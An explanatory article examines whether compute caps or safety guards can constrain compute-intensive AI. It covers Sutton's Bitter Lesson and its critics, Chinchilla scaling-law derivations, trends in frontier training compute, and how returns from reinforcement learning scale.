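# Compute-intensive AI and whether compute budgets or safety guards can constrain it

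## The Bitter Lesson, and what a limit on compute would have to do

Compute-intensive AI is artificial intelligence whose performance depends mainly on how much calculation goes into building and running it, and much less on rules or facts that programmers write by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known example. To build one, developers start with a neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and have computers adjust those numbers until the formula predicts text well. So far, more calculation has usually produced a better model.

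In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that general AI methods that can use more computation outperform, in the long run, methods into which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject. The essay's title has become the field's shorthand for this idea. The idea matters to people who want to slow AI down or make it safer, because if capability comes from computation, limiting computation seems like a way to control capability. The alternative is to leave computation alone and limit what a system may do. Both approaches have drawbacks, and how serious they are depends on why computation helps.

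### Compute, budgets and guards

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The FLOP figure for a training run is the total number of operations, not the number per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵.

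Training compute is the compute used to produce a model. The first and usually largest part is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time someone runs it. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

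A compute budget is any limit on how much compute someone can use, whether it is set by a developer, a user, a law or a shortage of chips. A guard is a training step, filter, monitor or rule meant to stop harmful behaviour no matter how much compute the system uses. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Limit | Small example |
| --- | --- |
| Developer's budget | A laboratory sets aside 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run and stops there |
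| User's budget | A customer lets a model work on each question for one minute at most |
| Chip shortage | A company wants 50,000 chips and can buy only 5,000 |
| Compute cap | A treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute threshold | A law makes developers report any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which they may still carry out |
| Guard: training step | A developer gives high scores to refusals when users ask for bomb-making instructions |
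| Guard: filter | A second program blocks dangerous answers before the user sees them |
| Guard: monitor | A program alerts a person when an AI agent opens files outside its task |
| Guard: rule | A bank forbids its staff to give the model access to payments |

Unlike the other measures, the threshold lets a developer who accepts the legal duties keep adding compute. It limits compute only if those duties are burdensome enough to deter developers from crossing it.

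### What Sutton argued

Sutton's evidence consists of four histories. In chess, most researchers had tried to program what good players understand about the game. The machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 instead relied on massive, deep search, following possible moves and replies many steps ahead on special hardware. Sutton recalls that the losing researchers dismissed this as brute force and said that people did not play that way. Go took the same course about twenty years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, but this effort proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered in Go. Programs played against themselves and used the results to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

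In the 1970s, DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for inferring a hidden sequence (the words) from an observed one (the sound), and did much more calculation. The statistical entrants won, and over the following decades statistical methods took over language processing in general. Deep learning then went further in the same direction. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Neural networks replaced all of these and kept only a few built-in ideas, chiefly convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every point of a picture.

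In all four cases, researchers first build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and pleases the researchers. Later this approach plateaus and even hinders further progress. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

Search and learning have this role because both can use more compute without anyone redesigning them. On a machine twice as fast, a chess program can examine twice as many positions in the same time, and a program that learns by self-play can play twice as many games. A hand-written rule about where to put a rook is no better on the faster machine. Sutton also distrusts such rules because he thinks the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects and other agents, are so endlessly complex that nobody will ever finish writing them down. He wants researchers to build in only the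 methods that can discover them.

All of this depends on the cost of a unit of computation continuing to fall exponentially. Sutton gives this trend, a generalised form of Moore's law, as the ultimate reason for the lesson. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Over a slightly longer time than a typical research project, massively more compute becomes available.

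### What happens if compute stays constant

Sutton argues that most AI researchers have mistakenly worked as if the available computation were constant, in which case human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". They see little growth in compute over the length of a project, so they rely on what they already know. But compute really is constant for a developer under a binding compute budget, meaning one that stops the developer from using compute it would otherwise have used, so Sutton's remark about human knowledge applies to that developer.

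The Bitter Lesson says that if compute keeps growing, methods that can use it will overtake methods that can't. A binding budget would stop that growth. This wouldn't refute the lesson, but we could no longer use the lesson to predict which methods will win. Expert knowledge would become valuable again, and so would better algorithms that get more out of the same compute.

A compute budget can be set in dollars or in FLOP, and the two have different effects. If a laboratory may spend $10 million on each training run and the price of compute halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much compute after ten years, and the condition for Sutton's lesson still holds. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP does keep compute constant, but it doesn't stop the fall in price that Sutton starts from. Under the same assumption, a run of that size would cost one thirty-second as much after ten years, so many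 more people could afford one.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and became better than any human player. Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider who wrote notes on Sutton's essay, guesses that the same approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, though he says he has no evidence for this. If he is right, the hardware of 1997 acted as a compute budget that favored a hybrid of search and human knowledge. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which drew on expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature concerned the value of a rook when a pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game of the match.

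A safety guard does not limit the growth in compute that the Bitter Lesson depends on, so the general method behind the guard keeps improving. A guard made of hand-written rules is also a form of built-in human knowledge. If it follows Sutton's pattern, it will help at first and then fall behind. This extends Sutton's argument to safety, which "The Bitter Lesson" does not discuss.

### Three senses of losing the advantage

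The claim that a limit would forfeit the advantage of compute-intensive AI can mean three things. The system could do less than it otherwise would, general methods could lose their lead over hand-built ones, or a developer could lose its position against rivals who do not face the limit.

In an invented example, a hand-built program scores 50 on a test however much compute it gets. A general method scores 10 after 10²¹ FLOP of training and gains 20 points with every tenfold increase, so it matches the hand-built program at 10²³ FLOP and reaches 90 at 10²⁵. Two companies, A and B, both plan to use the general method with 10²⁵ FLOP.

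| Limit on training compute | A's score | A's lead over the hand-built program | A's lead over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP for both | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP for A only | 70 | 20 | −20 |
| 10²² FLOP for both | 30 | −20 | 0 |

A cap of 10²² on both companies eliminates the general method's lead over the hand-built program and leaves A level with B. A cap of 10²⁴ on A alone puts A behind B, although the general method stays well ahead of the hand-built one. Under the lowest cap, neither company would accept a score of 30, because both could score 50 by going back to the hand-built program, or perhaps do better by combining the two methods. Real scores do not rise in such a straight line (the formulas fitted to them are called scaling laws), but caps would still affect the three columns differently. A regulator may want the loss in the first column, while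 a company will usually worry most about the last column.

### Brooks, Nielsen and the meaning of "ultimately"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He thinks that human knowledge has moved to other parts of the work rather than disappeared. People designed the convolutional front end of image networks so that the network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, which would have taken many orders of magnitude more computation. People also design the architecture for most new problems and label the training images, and Brooks counts labelling as building in knowledge just as much as programming it directly. His example of what goes wrong without such knowledge is a driving network that classified a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make that error, because people know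 that stop signs are red and can recognise red under changing light.

Sutton had already conceded convolution in his essay, so he and Brooks differ mostly over how much it matters. Convolution builds in a small piece of knowledge that holds for almost any picture, and it does not stop the network from using more compute. A commenter on Brooks's post made the useful point that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Brooks's point about labels is harder for Sutton to answer, and it has held up well, given how much AI laboratories now pay experts for training material.

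Brooks also disputes the premise about price. He cites computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip grow from one year to twenty. Self-driving cars, he notes, need about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain uses 20. He wants comparisons between methods to count everything that goes into each one, including human ingenuity, as well as its carbon emissions. If he is right about Moore's law, engineering and economics will limit compute even if nobody sets a budget. Nielsen agrees that a slowdown would gradually weaken the lesson, but he guesses that compute per unit of cost may still improve by a factor of a million or more over a few decades, through advances such as specialised chips and circuits stacked in three dimensions. He also expected organisations to become willing to spend far more on training, which would add compute even if its price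 stopped falling.

Nielsen's own objection is that when Sutton says general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, he could mean in five years or in a hundred, so a researcher can't use the essay to decide what to do in the next decade. Built-in knowledge also still does very well in some subjects. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of computing the behaviour of particles on a grid, where ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless until researchers build in the symmetries of the problem. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. Nobody trains a neural network to do the arithmetic of a pocket calculator, and mathematical insight has brought far more progress in factoring large whole numbers than faster chips have.

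A defender of Sutton can answer most of this from his essay, where he concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. But a fixed compute budget would rule out the long-term growth in compute that lets general methods overtake that knowledge. Nielsen's list is then a fair guide to where hand-built methods would hold up best under a cap, namely in subjects with an exact structure that people already know.

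*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress, contesting the slogan "scale is all you need" that some readers took from Sutton's essay. Sutton doesn't hold that view either. In a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need fancy algorithms, provided that they scale with computation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but distinguishes knowing about a domain from focusing on it. As scale grows, the builders of a protein-folding system need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

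The evidence on all sides is mostly anecdotal. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of the dispute between scale and built-in structure, classes Sutton's argument as historical and finds that controlled experiments are still missing. Two recent studies provide a little experimental evidence. In one of them, *When AI Designs AI* (2026), AI agents designed machine-learning methods in 36 matched comparisons that differed only in whether the agent received human reference papers and code. The human material helped in 20 comparisons, hurt in 15 and made no difference in one, about what chance would produce.

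*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives some contrary evidence, suggesting that hand-built additions can still help a strong model. Stop-and-report, a procedure the developers wrote, raised the average scores of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, in two sets of test environments, ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze. On a third test, Terminal-Bench, the changes were small and mixed. An earlier study by the same researchers had found that a more capable model, or more reasoning effort, often made a bigger difference than the choice of agent design. But both comparisons add or remove human knowledge for a given model, and Sutton's claim is about what happens as compute grows by large factors.

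### Whether language models follow the lesson

Supporters of ever larger language models often cite Sutton, even though these models learn from human writing and, increasingly, from material that experts produce to order. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments, which are practice tasks with scoring, to teach models how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this with the era of expert systems, when companies paid experts to turn their thinking into rules that a program could follow. Companies now pay experts for large numbers of worked examples, which the model learns to imitate. Patel concludes that the laboratories do not expect their models to learn on the job any time soon, since otherwise the effort would be pointless.

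Patel considers two replies. The first is that teaching a common skill once, during training, may be more efficient than having the model relearn it for every customer. He accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks that most jobs depend on skills particular to one company. The second is that the practice tasks only need to get the labs to an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn from experience. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* takes a middle position in its title and subtitle, which say that data shortages will slow runaway AI improvement but not prevent it.

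The comparison with expert systems is only partly fair to the laboratories. Expert systems needed new rules for each subject, whereas the same learning method absorbs worked examples from medicine, law or programming, and it can use more compute as it does so. But both rely on human experts, so if expert-made data improves capability, a developer that has reached its compute limit can keep improving its models by hiring more experts, as Sutton's remark about constant computation suggests.

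Sutton doubts that language models are a clear example of his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel told him that people use his essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton answered that language models clearly use massive computation, but that they scale only up to the limits of the internet and are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more case in which the approach that relied on human knowledge lost. The Decoder reported on an essay in which he and David Silver, who at the time led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, called for a move to such systems. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports him saying that we will have to see whether something supersedes language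 models.

He doesn't think synthetic data, which programs generate to supplement human writing, solves this problem either. He told Sequoia Capital that it is a big mistake, because any program that generates data describes a small world, and the real world is immensely more complex. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

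Patel's answer, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, is that human data can be a good starting point even if relying on it indefinitely is a mistake. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first superhuman Go program, learned from human games and was already better than any person, though AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better still. RL has similarly brought language models to gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel thinks it could not have done so if the models had not first learned to imitate people. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* relays a related point from Karpathy, an AI researcher, that animals do not learn from scratch either, since evolution supplies much of their ability before birth.

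Sutton grants that nothing is wrong in principle with starting from human knowledge, but he says that in practice people get locked into it, and methods that scale better then overtake them. This is a claim about researchers' habits, so it is hard to test in advance. He also told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years.

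Patel and Sutton disagree much more about where to start than about where AI will end up. Patel expects most future compute to go into learning from experience, and thinks that even if language models get there first, their successors will probably look like what Sutton has in mind. Such an agent would keep learning while in use, so training compute and inference compute would no longer be distinct. A cap that counted only the compute used before release would miss much of the compute that made the agent capable.

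## What training compute buys and what a cap takes away

A cap on training compute holds a system back only to the extent that training compute makes the system better. Researchers have been measuring this relation for language models since about 2020. They train many models of different sizes, record how well each one predicts text, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They can then use it to estimate how well a larger model will do before training it.

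Most scaling laws predict the loss, which is a model's average error on text it has not seen. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position a model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token counts as 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and as 0.11 if the model gave it 90%. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and OpenAI has shared such a measure for its base models over time, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*.

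### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two did not limit performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute multiplied it by about 0.89 (an exponent of about 0.05). The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, hardly mattered. The fitted formulas set no lower limit on the loss, although the researchers noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

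Kaplan and colleagues also gave a simple rule for estimating training compute. Passing one token through a network with N parameters takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, for a total of about 6N per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations.

Under this rule, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models, advising developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers mostly followed this advice, training several models with 175 to 530 billion parameters on only about 300 billion tokens each.

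Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and data should instead grow at the same rate, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run. The schedule sets how quickly training adjusts the parameters, and one designed for a long run makes a shorter run look worse than it needs to. The earlier models were also much smaller. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it did better across a large range of tests.

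Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a model of finite size, and B/D^b the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. The last two terms together make up the reducible loss. A, B, a and b, like E, are constants that researchers estimate from their training runs. (The paper writes α and β for the two exponents.)

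Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had used 20. Its error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that the cause was their fitting program, which had stopped before it reached the best values. Rounding in the published paper made the fit look even worse.

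| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so it supports the advice developers took from the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that this advice holds under various changes to the method.

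### The best loss a budget can buy

Suppose a developer may use C FLOP and no more. Because C = 6ND, choosing the number of parameters also settles the number of tokens, at D = C/(6N). The reducible loss then depends on N alone:

A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b

As the model grows, the first term falls and the second rises, since a larger model leaves less compute for reading text. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the sum is smallest when

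aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At this point, making the model slightly larger would remove exactly as much loss as the lost text would add. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(a/(a+b)), with G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

When these values go back into the formula, both terms turn out to contain the same power of C, and the best achievable loss is

L_best = E + K(C/6)^(−ab/(a+b)), with K = A/G^a + B·G^b

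So the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a+b). If a and b were equal, the magnitude of this exponent would be half of a, because the developer has to split each increase in compute between a bigger model and more text. The magnitude is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones, so halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute on the original fit, or 49 times on the corrected one.

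### What a tenfold cut costs

A cap that cuts a developer's compute to a tenth raises the reducible loss by a factor of 1.43 (10^0.155) with the original constants, or 1.51 (10^0.178) with the corrected ones. On the corrected fit, the best model for a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP would have about 310 billion parameters and train on about 5.3 trillion tokens. With 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have about 96 billion parameters and train on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

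| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, original fit | Total loss, original fit | Reducible loss, corrected fit | Total loss, corrected fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ | 0.101 | 1.795 | 0.063 | 1.880 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.145 | 1.838 | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.207 | 1.900 | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10²³ | 0.295 | 1.988 | 0.215 | 2.032 |

Cutting training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP raises the reducible loss by about half on the corrected fit, but raises the total loss by only 2.5%. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token drops from 14.8% to 14.1%.

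Every further tenfold cut in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same 1.43 or 1.51, so two cuts roughly double it and three roughly triple it. Each cut adds more loss than the one before, but the increase is smooth, so the formula gives no natural level for a cap. A cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP needs a reason from outside the formula, such as evidence that a dangerous ability appears above that level. A developer limited to a tenth of its competitor's compute has about one and a half times the competitor's reducible loss, whether the competitor uses 10²³ FLOP or 10²⁷.

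These figures assume that the formula holds far outside the range in which anyone has fitted it. The models used to fit it had up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, or at most about 5 × 10²² FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones, with up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The formula had described the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly predicts larger runs more accurately. On one set of runs, its error for the most distant predictions was about a sixth of Chinchilla's when the fit used only some of the smaller runs, but nearly the same when it used all of them. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on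 scaling laws, warns that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting procedure can change the conclusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model. The factor of 1.4 to 1.5 is therefore a rough guide, particularly at the frontier, where a cap would limit training.

### From loss to what a model can do

People care about what a model can do rather than its loss. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives a first idea of how much a small difference in loss can matter. On the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, which was more than 7 points higher than Gopher. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenfold cut in compute raises total loss by 2.5% or more, so its effect could be quite noticeable in use.

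Predicting abilities from loss is harder in general, because scores on some tasks do not improve smoothly. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models fail almost completely at a task and larger ones suddenly succeed. If such jumps are real and nobody can predict them, a regulator can't know which abilities lie just above a cap, or whether the cap already allows an ability it was meant to prevent.

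Sceptics reply that the jump often comes from how people score the task. In an invented ten-step task where an answer counts only if every step is right, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per step it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 90% about 35%. The model's skill at each step improved steadily, but anyone who looked only at finished answers would see almost no progress and then a sharp rise. Testers who also scored individual steps could have predicted the rise.

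This is a good argument against treating emergence as mysterious. It is less reassuring for someone setting a cap, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line, for example, may not run at all. The argument also requires the underlying skill to improve steadily, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance improves with scale on some tasks and plateaus or gets worse on others.

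Recent attempts to predict task scores have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores relate to pretraining loss. The scores closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites more favourable work, which found that task accuracy often follows simple power laws in training compute when researchers control the conditions. Conditions vary outside the laboratory, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models with the same training compute can perform differently on tasks because they learned from different data.

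*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a trained neural network instead of a formula to predict a model's task scores. The network takes the model's scores from earlier in training, along with its losses on individual tokens, and predicts its later scores. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. So task scores are somewhat predictable, but this method needs a record of the model's progress so far, which means it can help a developer during a training run but not a legislator choosing a compute cap years in advance.

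A cap on training compute also doesn't limit some things that affect a model's scores after training. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts performance from both training compute and context, the text a user supplies along with the question. The formula held over three orders of magnitude of training compute for versions of Meta's Llama 2 models. Both factors have diminishing returns. Users of a capped model can still give it more relevant context, up to the limit it can handle.

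*Prescriptive Scaling* seems the most useful of these for setting a cap, because it estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute, not the average. A regulator who wants to rule out an ability has to worry about the most skilful developer under the cap. But the estimate reflects the methods available at the time, and the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve.

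### What limits scaling without a cap

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, a tenfold cut returns a developer to the compute level of about 17 months earlier. Growth this fast needs more text, time, electricity and money every year, and any of these could run short before a government imposes a limit.

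Under the Chinchilla formula, a shortage of text limits how much extra compute can improve a model. Once a developer has used all the useful text it can find, the term B/D^b stops falling, and extra compute can only go into a larger model. At the best balance between model size and data, each of the two terms makes up roughly half of the reducible loss. So after the text runs out, even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the remaining reducible loss, however much text the developer had. The formula assumes fresh text and does not cover repeated or machine-made text, so this limit applies if developers find no substitute.

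Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. A company can't keep lengthening its runs, because rivals can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI thinks this limit could slow overall growth after 2027 unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

More chips need more power. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that better hardware, less precise number formats and longer runs have roughly halved each year the power needed for a given amount of training compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, a frontier run would still need about two and a half times as much power each year. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the combined power needs of all AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice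 what New York City consumes. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite a later Epoch AI count of about 20 million chips, which should double roughly every nine months. They also describe local protests over electricity prices, water and the environment, which could restrict compute in some places even if no one intended to control AI capabilities.

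Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the cost of training the largest models had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and that the most advanced ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies spend far more on compute in total, including for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors have kept paying so far, and money does not yet look like a firm limit, although economists quoted by Satariano and colleagues worry that spending is outpacing profits.

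### Where training compute stands

Epoch AI publishes estimates for individual models. They cover the final training run and carry considerable uncertainty.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
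| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

A developer limited to a tenth of Grok 4's training compute would have the same amount as was used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came out 19 months before Grok 4. With today's methods, the developer would use that compute to train a much better model than Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release, probably more because of secrecy than because scaling had paused. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in its largest run ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's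 latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 online. Neither article gives a figure in FLOP. If each of 100,000 chips averaged 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for a hundred days, the run would have used about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4. The speed and duration are assumptions, so the true total could easily be several times higher or lower. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time Astra came out. There isn't enough public information to tell whether any developer has reached that level.

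These estimates are also a problem for judging caps because Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores when developers disclose too little. The inferred figures are reasonable for a rough count of large models, but they can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, because the method assumes that it does.

More compute also has not guaranteed a better product. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times more compute than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run instead used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although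 OpenAI probably used more in total, including experiments. OpenAI had found that, for the time being, it could gain more by using compute for training after pretraining.

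## Compute used after pretraining, and limits on how long a model may work

After pretraining, more compute can improve a model's results in three ways. The developer can train the model further with RL. Whoever runs the finished model can let it write out more reasoning before it answers, or have it attempt the same task many times. A cap on training compute limits RL but not longer reasoning or repeated attempts, which use inference compute. Users and developers often limit inference compute anyway to save money.

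### What more RL buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) to measure how performance improves with RL. Their models attempted maths problems whose answers a program could check. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of new problems that the models got right:

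R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The pass rate rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

ScaleRL, the best recipe tested, had a ceiling of 61% of the problems solved, higher than the ceilings of several recipes published by AI companies. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

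On a curve like this, a compute cap can remove almost none of a developer's possible gain or almost all of it. With B at about 2, as it was for ScaleRL, a developer who uses ten times M gets 99% of the possible gain. A tenth of that compute gives 50%, and a hundredth gives 1%. In pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold cut in compute raises the reducible loss by roughly the same proportion.

Developers can also raise the ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the last layer of the network raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, which Khatri and colleagues connect with the Bitter Lesson. A developer under a tight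 compute cap would have reason to choose methods that do well in short runs.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the performance curve typically flattens only at a late stage, far beyond what most compute-limited developers can reach. Within the range tested, a straight line against the logarithm of compute also fitted very well. Predictions from both formulas were reliable up to twice the compute for maths, but less so for coding and planning. It is therefore hard to tell from a run of ordinary size how much a cap on further RL would limit performance.

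### RL compared with longer reasoning

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that RL turns compute into performance much less efficiently than longer reasoning does. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% when RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

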